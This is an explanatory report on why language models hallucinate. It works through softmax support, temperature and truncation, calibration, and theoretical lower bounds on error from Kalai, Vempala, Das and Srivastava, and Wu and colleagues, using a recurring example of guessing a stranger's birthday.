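# Model complexity, unconstrained output and hallucination in language models

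## What are hallucination, model complexity and output space?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and then train to follow requests. These models write fluent prose and working code, but they also write false statements that read just like true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. One popular explanation is that a complex model with nothing to limit its output could write almost anything, and most of what it could write is false or meaningless. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on what "complex" and "limit" mean, since each word has several meanings.

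This report uses the question "On what date was this little-known person born?" as an example throughout. Leaving out 29 February, there are 365 possible answers, one true and 364 false. A model can also decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and requested an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

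Birthdays make a good test because they follow no pattern. A person's name, job and home town don't help predict the date, so anyone who hasn't seen it can only guess, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. No algorithm could learn to do this from the photographs, though one can learn to tell cats from dogs.

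### From next tokens to whole answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, one model splits "DEEPSEEK" into D/EEP/SEE/K. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Models answer questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", "Charles" should be very likely, and once "Charles" is added, so should "Darwin".

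The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and −5, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.0067. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.7306, 0.2688 and 0.0007.

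The probability of a whole answer follows from the product rule. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and carry on to a special end token that marks the answer as finished:

p(y₁ … yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

When there is a question, every factor also depends on the question. Suppose a model answers the birthday question in the form day-month. If it gives "15" a probability of 0.04, the hyphen 0.99, "06" 0.10 and the end token 0.98, the answer "15-06" has probability 0.04 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.98, or about 0.0039 (roughly 1 in 260). The model has no record, apart from this product, of how likely 15 June is to be true.

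### Which strings can a model produce?

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax gives every token some probability in every context. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite string also has some probability of being the output, including all 365 dates and any amount of gibberish. A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, and a model's output space is the set of all strings it can produce. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the infinite set of finite strings, and the support of an unrestricted softmax model is that entire set. In practice people cap the length, and *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) builds this into its definitions by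 giving zero probability to any string over a maximum length. The cap makes the support finite but still very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of exactly ten tokens.

Training also pushes the model to give every token some probability. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* that the standard training loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one token that appears in the training text. Spreading a little probability over all tokens avoids this. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) treat a trained model as a blend of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform distribution that gives every word a little probability. They call this an idealized assumption, but it helps explain why a model that is good at scoring text can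 still produce rubbish when sampled.

There are two ways to narrow such a distribution, and people often confuse them. One is to redistribute probability within the support. Temperature does this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of the three toy tokens go from 0.7306, 0.2688 and 0.0007 to about 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0000007. The third token is now very unlikely but still possible.

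The other is to shrink the support by truncation, which sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Removing the third toy token leaves the first two with probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269, almost unchanged, and means the third can never appear. The most extreme truncation keeps only the most likely token at each step, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies as greedy decoding.

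The difference matters most when the narrowing suppresses the correct answer. Enough repeated draws will still produce a true birthday that a low temperature has made unlikely, but no number of draws will produce one that truncation has removed. Further training is like temperature in this respect, because it changes the scores but leaves softmax in place, so every string keeps some probability, however small. Temperature and truncation use only the model's own probabilities, so they help with truth only to the extent that the false answers are the improbable ones.

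### What counts as a hallucination?

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues count the string "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error, but they do not treat every error as a hallucination, and a misspelled greeting misleads nobody. By this definition, almost none of the strings in a language model's support (those it gives nonzero probability) are hallucinations, because a random string of ten tokens is practically never a readable statement. The size of the support is therefore a poor guide to the risk of hallucination, which depends on how much probability the model gives to plausible falsehoods. For the birthday question, those are mainly the 364 wrong dates.

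A model's statement can contradict a text that the user supplied, or it can be false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, calls the first kind of error an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one. In its intrinsic example, a user supplies an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary says that the regulator rejected it. In its extrinsic example, the model claims that "the Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885. No such animal existed, and the input neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A wrong birthday is also extrinsic, unless the user has supplied a biography that contains the date.

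Intrinsic errors can occur even when the input is short. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question has only one D. This may be partly because the network receives the word as tokens rather than letters.

Papers define hallucination differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that separates hallucination from factuality. On that view, judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas a hallucination is a failure to match the evidence the model was supposed to use. A model that faithfully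 repeats a mistake from its training data has therefore said something false without hallucinating in the strict sense. The broader definition is more convenient for the birthday question because it counts a wrong date as a hallucination whatever its origin. It also counts a statement that has no support in a supplied text, even if the statement is true.

### Entropy and calibration

The support is only the set of possible answers. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability among them. It is the average of −log₂ p over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities and measured in bits. If a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If it puts half its probability on 15 June and divides the rest equally among the other dates, the entropy falls to about 5.3 bits, though the support is still all 365 dates. If it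 puts all its probability on 15 June, the entropy is zero. These values don't depend on whether 15 June is correct, so a model can have very low entropy and still be wrong every time.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often those statements are true. The standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model can be perfectly calibrated without having any information about the right answers. Suppose a model gives every date a 1/365 probability of being a stranger's birthday. If it is asked for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers and answers every time with a date drawn from those probabilities, it will get about 10 right, which is the rate the probabilities imply. The other 3,640 or so answers will be hallucinations.

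The similar-sounding term "entropy calibration" has a different meaning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human text (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to what people wrote). This compares how unpredictable the model's own text is with how poorly the model predicts human text. It tests the whole distribution over text, and a model could pass it while getting every birthday wrong.

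### Three meanings of complexity

The simplest measure of complexity is the parameter count, and most experiments use it because it is easy to look up. Cao and colleagues, for example, compare models by parameter count, including seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. But models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Developers often train larger models on different data, and the training details are not public for three of the four families in that study. A difference between a small model and a large one may therefore come from something other than size.

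Expressiveness is a property of the model class, meaning all the distributions that one architecture can represent as its parameters vary. A model can be very large without being very expressive. A trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues use the examples "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model has to give "her mind" the same probability after each, whatever its parameters. Yet a full trigram table for a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have 125 trillion entries, more than a thousand times the parameter count of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

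The VC dimension, a measure from learning theory named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to a family of yes/no rules. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, each interval on a line gives a rule that labels numbers inside the interval "yes" and all others "no". These rules can label the points 3 and 8 in all four possible ways, because an interval can contain both points, only 3, only 8, or neither. They cannot label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

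The VC dimension of intervals equals their number of parameters, the two endpoints, but a family of rules with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* describes such a family, based on the sign of a sine wave whose frequency is the only adjustable parameter. Making the wave oscillate fast enough lets it fit any labeling of suitably placed points, however many there are. VC dimension matters because it governs how much data learning takes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) explains that a family of yes/no rules is learnable in the standard sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" here means that some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

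We can turn a language model into a yes/no rule by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. We can also apply VC dimension to the facts themselves. Suppose there are n people and one claim about each, such as "Ana was born on 3 March". Any combination of these claims could be true, so the possible states of the world can label them in every way. Among any n + 1 different claims of this kind, two must concern the same person, and those two cannot both be true. The VC dimension is therefore exactly n, the number of people. This complexity comes from the birthdays and is present whatever the model's size, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues can prove lower bounds on the errors of pretrained models.

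### The hypothesis

The popular version of the claim appears in beginners' guides. Coursera's *AI Hallucinations* lists model complexity among the causes and warns of a model "so complex that it lacks constraints" on the kind of outputs it could produce. It recommends limiting the model's "probabilistic range". Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?* puts "Limit possible outcomes" first in its advice and suggests using regularization, a training penalty on extreme predictions. Neither page offers measurements, and regularization does not shrink the set of strings to which a softmax model gives nonzero probability.

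Coursera's wording also mistakenly treats a lack of constraints as a consequence of complexity. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, after blending it with a uniform distribution. This model is very simple by modern standards, yet it gives every string a nonzero probability, and its text became nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that its counts had never recorded in that position. Conversely, anyone can restrict the output of an enormous model to the words "yes" and "no". Complexity and freedom of output vary independently, so each needs its own test.

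The hypothesis then has two parts. The first is that more expressive models hallucinate more when their output is unrestricted. Whether they do can depend on whether one counts hallucinations as a share of all responses or only of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The second is that restricting the output, either by removing strings from the support or by lowering their probability, makes hallucination less frequent.

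## Why does a model trained on true text still produce falsehoods?

Some hallucinations come from the training data. Web text contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and models repeat them. Cleaning the data would remove that source but wouldn't stop a model from inventing details such as birthdays. Any finite collection of documents leaves out some facts, and a model that predicts text well has to assign some probability to them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this can be enough to produce falsehoods even when every training document is true.

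### Facts the training text leaves out

Imagine a town of 1,000 people and a stream of documents, each of which correctly states the birthday of one resident picked at random. A developer trains a model on 1,609 of these documents. Some residents appear several times and about 200 never appear, so the next document has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This 20% is the missing mass, the probability of drawing something that isn't in the sample.

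The developer can estimate the missing mass without knowing how many people live in the town. About 322 residents should appear in exactly one document, and dividing 322 by the 1,609 documents gives a singleton rate of 0.20. This matches the missing mass because the singleton rate is the share of documents about a person who would be new to someone who had read all the other documents. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

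A good predictor of the next document would give each of the 800 birthdays it has read a probability of 1/1,000. It would divide the remaining 20% equally among the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 residents (365 dates each), giving each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which means that the statements it assigns any given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of the documents. But 20% of the statements it generates are about people it has never read about, and 364 in 365 of those are false. It therefore has a hallucination rate of about 19.9%, even though it learned only from true documents.

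Kalai and Vempala prove a general version. For a model trained on n documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is the distance between the model's distribution and a perfectly calibrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem's two main assumptions are that facts are sparse, meaning that false statements of the relevant kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that unseen statements are indistinguishable, meaning that nothing in the training data makes one more likely to be true than another. It also uses a simplified setting, with at most one fact per document, no prompts and a world that never changes. Kalai and Vempala expect most of these simplifications to make hallucination less common than it would be in practice, though they concede that documents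 containing several facts might make hallucination rarer.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well. But if a computer generates the whole sentence from the same probabilities, the sentence describes a lunch that almost certainly never happened. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

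Birthdays fit the theorem less well. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term on the right is 300/364, or about 0.82. This exceeds the singleton rate of 0.20, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound. Unseen statements about birthdays are also not equally likely to be true, since knowing one resident's birthday rules out 364 other statements about that person. Kalai and Vempala have a relaxed version that allows for such differences, but it makes the same term about five times larger in the town. The direct calculation above is still correct, but a different theorem is needed to support it in general.

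The bound can't be improved much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorizes every fact it has seen, gives unseen statements a total probability equal to the singleton rate, and spreads that probability evenly among them. It is a poor language model, but it is very nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

The theorem also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and several indexes, so few should be singletons. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause, because a network has to store references alongside everything else it learns. The theorem does not make errors in arithmetic inevitable either, because a model can learn a rule that covers cases it has never seen.

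### From writing statements to recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general bound by comparing the tasks of producing and recognizing valid statements. They divide a set of plausible statements into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. In the town example, V contains 1,000 statements and E contains 364,000.

They then set a test called Is-It-Valid, where the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be chosen.

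Any language model can take this test. Look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and answer "valid" if it is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Otherwise answer "invalid". Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this procedure gets wrong, and err for the share of the model's own output that is false. The two are related by

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

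The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that the source of the training text gives them.

In the town, the threshold is 1/364,000. The 800 birthdays in the training data are far above it, at 1/1,000 each, and the 73,000 statements about unknown residents are just below it, at 1/365,000 each. The model therefore labels the 800 birthdays "valid" and everything else "invalid", and its only mistakes are the 200 true birthdays missing from the training data. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. Both the model and the source assign 80% of their probability to the 800 statements above the threshold, so δ is zero, and |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. The bound therefore implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements must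 be false. The true figure, as before, is about 19.9%.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the test mistakes are false statements that the model rates too highly. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, so these errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. Below it, the test mistakes are true statements that the model rates too low. If their total probability in the source is b, they make up b/2 of the test. The model must give everything below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. Very little of this can go to true statements, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to falsehoods. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

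This argument does not depend on the network's architecture or size, or on whether it generates one token at a time. Complexity matters only in how it affects the terms of the bound. If the facts follow no pattern, err_iiv will be large for any model.

### Why training keeps δ small

A model could escape the bound by having a large δ, but ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x from the source. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by some number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the model originally put a total of Q above the threshold and the source puts P there, the loss changes by

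log(1 + (s − 1)Q) − P log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q − P, which has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change to s lowers the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. For example, a model with 90% of its probability above the threshold, when the source has 80%, could cut its average loss by about 0.044 (in natural logarithms) by setting s to about 0.44. Gradient-based training is designed to find this kind of improvement.

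The argument applies only to a network flexible enough to make the adjustment, and it concerns the loss on new text from the source. A model could get a lower loss on its training set by giving the 200 missing residents zero probability, but its loss on new text would become infinite as soon as a document mentioned one of them.

Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that compares the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two agreed closely after pretraining and much less closely after reinforcement learning. This support is indirect, because choosing among given answers is different from generating facts, and δ measures calibration at only one threshold.

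### When 20% of birthdays appear once

The town had no prompts, whereas people usually ask a model about someone in particular. Kalai and colleagues extend their result to questions, and allow the training text to contain "I don't know" as a valid answer. For questions whose answers are random and unrelated to one another, and with N training examples, they show that with a probability of at least 99%

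err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, excluding examples where the answer is "I don't know", and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is only about 0.005, a great improvement on the 0.82 in the earlier theorem.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a 20% singleton rate, meaning that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. Base models would then be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure is rounded. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18.0%, and a matching result shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, but this is due to slack in the proof and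 doesn't mean that smaller datasets produce fewer errors.

In the theory, the model can memorize every singleton, and the errors are on people who never appear in the training data. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many such people there are. Since the training data contain no information about a missing person's birthday, the proof can treat the date as chosen at random after training. On average, the labels implied by the model's probabilities for the 365 dates will then be wrong on half of the Is-It-Valid items about that person, whatever those labels are. Errors on missing people therefore add up to half the missing mass, and the proof doubles this to get the full missing mass.

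Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text is not a general solution to hallucination, according to the analysis in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the text answers 60% of birthday questions and declines the other 40%, whoever the question is about. A calibrated model will copy those proportions. Asked about someone whose birthday it doesn't know, it says "I don't know" 40% of the time and names a date at random the other 60%. It is imitating how often people in its training text admit ignorance, which doesn't depend on what the model itself knows. The paper contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in training data and which models rarely get wrong.

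### When the model is too simple

Making the model more expressive wouldn't help with the missing birthdays. But other errors occur because the model can't represent a pattern that is in the data. For example, a straight line can't separate the points inside a circle from those outside, no matter how many examples it is fitted to.

To measure this, Kalai and colleagues consider every setting of a model's parameters and every possible threshold, and ask for the lowest error rate on the Is-It-Valid test that any combination achieves. Call it opt. For questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them right, they prove

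err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

This bound has no calibration term, so a model class that can't recognize the right answers can't avoid errors by being miscalibrated. The bound also works with just two options, where the earlier formula gives no useful bound because |V|/|E| is too large.

In this example, the sentences about the man and the woman who were "completely out of…" can end only with "his mind" or "her mind". A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability, h, in both cases, so it is wrong with probability 1 − h about the woman and h about the man. If the two sentences are equally common, the average error rate is one half whatever h is, and more data can't change this. A model that used the previous eight words would have "She" or "He" in its context and could get both right, but a full table of nine-word sequences over a 50,000-word vocabulary would need about 2 × 10⁴² entries. A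 neural network can use the distant word without storing such a table.

The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" look like a modern case. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 failed at this task, but DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out and checking one letter at a time. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the difference comes from what each model can do with it, and in cases like these a more capable model hallucinates less.

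The popular hypothesis is right about simple models in one sense. Trigram models are naturally calibrated for individual tokens, yet nobody worried much about their hallucinations, because they mostly wrote gibberish. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model must produce readable statements before it can produce plausible false ones. Going from a trigram model to a modern network therefore turns some nonsense into hallucinations. But this effect should fade once almost everything a model writes makes sense, and it gives no reason to expect a fluent model to hallucinate more as it grows.

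Image generators show more visually what happens when a network can't reproduce a sharp pattern. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a network that estimates the score, the direction in which the image's probability rises fastest. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on single numbers drawn from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers they then generated fell between neighboring clusters, where there was no training data.

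Halfway between two clusters, the correct score jumps abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learned a smoothed version of this jump, so some samples stayed between the clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the correct score, they saw no samples in the gaps. Adding training data or moving the clusters further apart also made such samples rarer.

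They found similar errors in pictures. One set of training images had three columns, which could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. The blending seems to happen in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lie between images with a square at the top and images with one at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute the extra fingers to interpolation too, but by analogy, since nobody knows the correct score for photographs of hands.

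These experiments show that a smooth approximation can produce things that the training data exclude, and that a better approximation removes them. They don't show how much this happens in text, where a language model picks from a list of separate tokens and can't output a blend of 3 March and 15 June. Aithal and colleagues list the amount of data, the spacing of the clusters and the number of denoising steps as the three factors that govern the rate, and network size is not among them. Larger networks can probably fit sharper jumps, but this is an inference.

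### What if a model gives up calibration?

The Is-It-Valid bound implies that a model which never errs on the town's birthdays must be miscalibrated. For example, a model could state only the 800 birthdays it has read, each with a probability of 1/800. It would then put all of its probability above the threshold, where the source puts 80%, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In their 2026 article, they add that models with good further training should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

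Miscalibration alone does not prevent falsehoods. Suppose another model states the 800 known birthdays correctly and claims that each of the other 200 residents was born on 1 January. Its δ is also about 0.2, because the source gives almost no probability to those extra claims. Yet nearly 20% of its statements are false, the same share as for the calibrated model. The two miscalibrated models have the same δ but very different error rates because they differ in where they put the probability that the calibrated model spread over the unknown residents.

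Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this the center of their theory. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, every hallucination must be an innovation, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They prove, without relying on calibration, that the converse almost holds under the same two assumptions as before, sparse facts and indistinguishable unseen statements. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. Any particular unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So if a model gives some probability to even one of them, its hallucination rate is positive with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

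The same reasoning gives a rate. For any chosen failure probability f greater than K/|U|, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − f:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(f·|U|))

Suppose there are a million unseen statements and at most 1,000 facts, and a model has an innovation rate of 20%. With 95% confidence, at least 19.6% of its output is false. Das and Srivastava also give a bound that holds with 99.9% confidence in this example. It is based on the idea that a model can either spread out its guesses, so that most are false, or concentrate them, so that its favored statement is probably false. But this bound divides the innovation rate by 1,001, one more than the maximum number of facts, so the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only 0.02%.

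Das and Srivastava also show that, for a given innovation rate, the size of the training set makes no difference to hallucination. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which needs fewer assumptions than the one above, becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough, but this doesn't mean that enough data would cure hallucination. More data can still help by reducing the missing mass, so that a good predictor needs to innovate less.

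They ran two small experiments. In the first, they trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1, on biographical records with seven fields such as name, birthplace and employer. Every record that a model made up was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. Models with n of 4 or more rarely made anything up, presumably because a longer context let them copy whole records. The second experiment used 2,350 customer reviews, and the two rates were again close. However, the judges, one human and four language models, were asked only whether each text was, or could be, a review, so the experiment measured whether the output made sense as a review, not whether it was true.

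A more basic limitation of the theory is that it treats anything absent from the source as a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as one. Real models write new sentences all the time, and many are true because they paraphrase a known fact or follow from a rule. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly say that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it anywhere. The assumption that unseen statements are indistinguishable fails in such cases, so the link between innovation and hallucination no longer holds. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could also let a model keep saying new things while hallucinating less. For a fact such as a stranger's birthday, that feedback would have to come from someone who knows the date.

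## In theory, does restricting the model or its range of outputs prevent falsehoods?

Before a model answers any questions, its developer could try to prevent falsehoods by limiting the class of models that training can produce, using prior knowledge to narrow down which sets of facts are possible, or limiting the range of strings that the model can output. Theorists have studied all three approaches, mostly in idealized settings where every training example is true.

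### Choosing between two models

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) imagine a source that produces random training examples, all of them true. A learning algorithm builds a model from n of these examples without being told which other statements are true.

Suppose the model class contains just two models, one of which never errs. The first theorem in "No Free Lunch" shows that even then, no number of true examples is enough in every case to show which one to pick.

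In a simple example, all possible statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. One model, Left, draws its statements uniformly from the left side of the line, and another, Right, draws uniformly from the right side. The world is either a left world or a right world. In a left world, every point on the left side is true, and so is a large but finite set of points scattered at random over the right side. The source draws from the left side with probability one half, and otherwise picks one of the scattered points. A right world is the same with the sides swapped.

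In a left world, Left never errs, while Right errs every time because a uniform draw from a continuous stretch has zero probability of landing on one of finitely many points. In a right world, the reverse is true. The algorithm therefore only has to determine which kind of world it is in, but in both, about half of the examples come from each side and look evenly spread there.

The only evidence of which kind of world the examples come from is a repeated point, which a finite set of points will eventually produce. Wu and colleagues make repeats rare by scattering more than 2n² points for n examples. With 1,000 examples, there are over 2 million scattered points, about 500 of the examples come from them, and the chance of any repeat is at most about 6%. Without a repeat, the examples have exactly the same distribution in both kinds of world, so the algorithm can do no better than guess at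 random. The theorem guarantees that for any algorithm and any n, there is a world in which the algorithm has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the model that is always wrong.

In any one of these worlds, a large enough training set would contain repeats and reveal the answer. The theorem rules out a training set size that works for every world. The example is artificial, but the proof extends to other pairs of models that differ enough from each other and spread their probability smoothly enough for repeats to be rare.

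The result is surprising because learning theory has a well-known guarantee for small classes. Given enough data, an algorithm can pick from any finite class a model whose distance from the source is at most about three times the smallest distance in the class. Distance means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of statements. In a left world, Left is 0.5 from the source and Right is 1 from it. Three times 0.5 is 1.5, so both models satisfy the guarantee, even though Left is always correct and Right is always wrong.

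The algorithm fails because it has to return one of the two models. If it could return any distribution, it could repeat its training examples and never state a falsehood. In this case, a smaller model class makes hallucination harder to avoid. Wu and colleagues also point out that a model within distance ε of the source has a hallucination rate of at most ε. A class rich enough to contain the source's distribution would therefore keep hallucination low, given enough data to find that distribution. But developers can't verify either condition, because they don't know the source's distribution.

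### Knowing which sets of facts are possible

To produce anything new, an algorithm needs some prior knowledge of how facts fit together. Wu and colleagues represent this knowledge as a family of candidate fact sets, one of which is the real one. Their second theorem states that if the family has a finite VC dimension d, then about

n = (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, up to a constant factor. Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, not the miscalibration term of the pretraining bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model has a hallucination rate below ε and is at least as informative as the source. The developer can choose how to measure information, for example by entropy or by how much probability a model gives to statements outside the training data.

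The learning rule has three steps:

1. Keep every candidate fact set that contains all the training examples.
2. Consider only models that give a total probability of less than ε to statements outside each surviving candidate.
3. Among these models, choose the most informative.

The real fact set always survives the first step, because all the examples are true. Any model that passes the second step therefore has a hallucination rate below ε, however few examples there are. The sample size matters for the third step, because with enough examples every surviving candidate contains all but a fraction ε of what the source produces. The source's own distribution then passes the second step too, so the most informative model is at least as informative as the source.

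For example, suppose each document correctly names a day on which Ana lived in Vienna, and the developer knows that she lived there for one unbroken period. The candidate fact sets are intervals of days, which have a VC dimension of 2. For a hallucination rate below 5% with 99% confidence, the formula gives (2 × 3.00 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 212 documents. If Ana lived there for 20 years, these documents leave at least 97% of the days unmentioned. But every interval consistent with the documents contains all the days between the earliest and the latest mentioned, so the model can safely name any of them. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but 212 documents are more than enough here. If the days mentioned are chosen at random, the chance that more than 5% of Ana's stay falls outside the range they span is only about 0.02%.

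Birthdays are much harder. In the town of 1,000 people, the VC dimension is 1,000, and the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 60,000 documents. If each document is about a random resident, about 3,000 would be enough, but only because they would cover about 95% of residents. After 1,609 documents, when 20% of residents are missing, no statement about a missing resident's birthday belongs to every surviving candidate. The rule would still keep the hallucination rate below 5%, but it would do so by putting about 95% of the probability on birthdays already in the documents. Prior knowledge about the set of facts helps most when the facts have a pattern, so that some can be inferred from others.

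Wu and colleagues also prove that some families need about d/ε examples, a lower bound that matches the upper bound except for a logarithmic factor. They take 2d + 1 statements, of which the first is always true and exactly d of the others are true. The source nearly always repeats the first statement and occasionally produces one of the other d truths. With too few examples, at least half of those d truths are likely to be missing from the training data. To be as informative as the source, a model has to give some probability to statements it hasn't encountered, and each of these is at least as likely to be false as true.

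The VC dimension describes the worst case, and some families with a large VC dimension are much easier. If all the candidate fact sets share a huge number of statements, a model can draw on those without learning anything about the rest.

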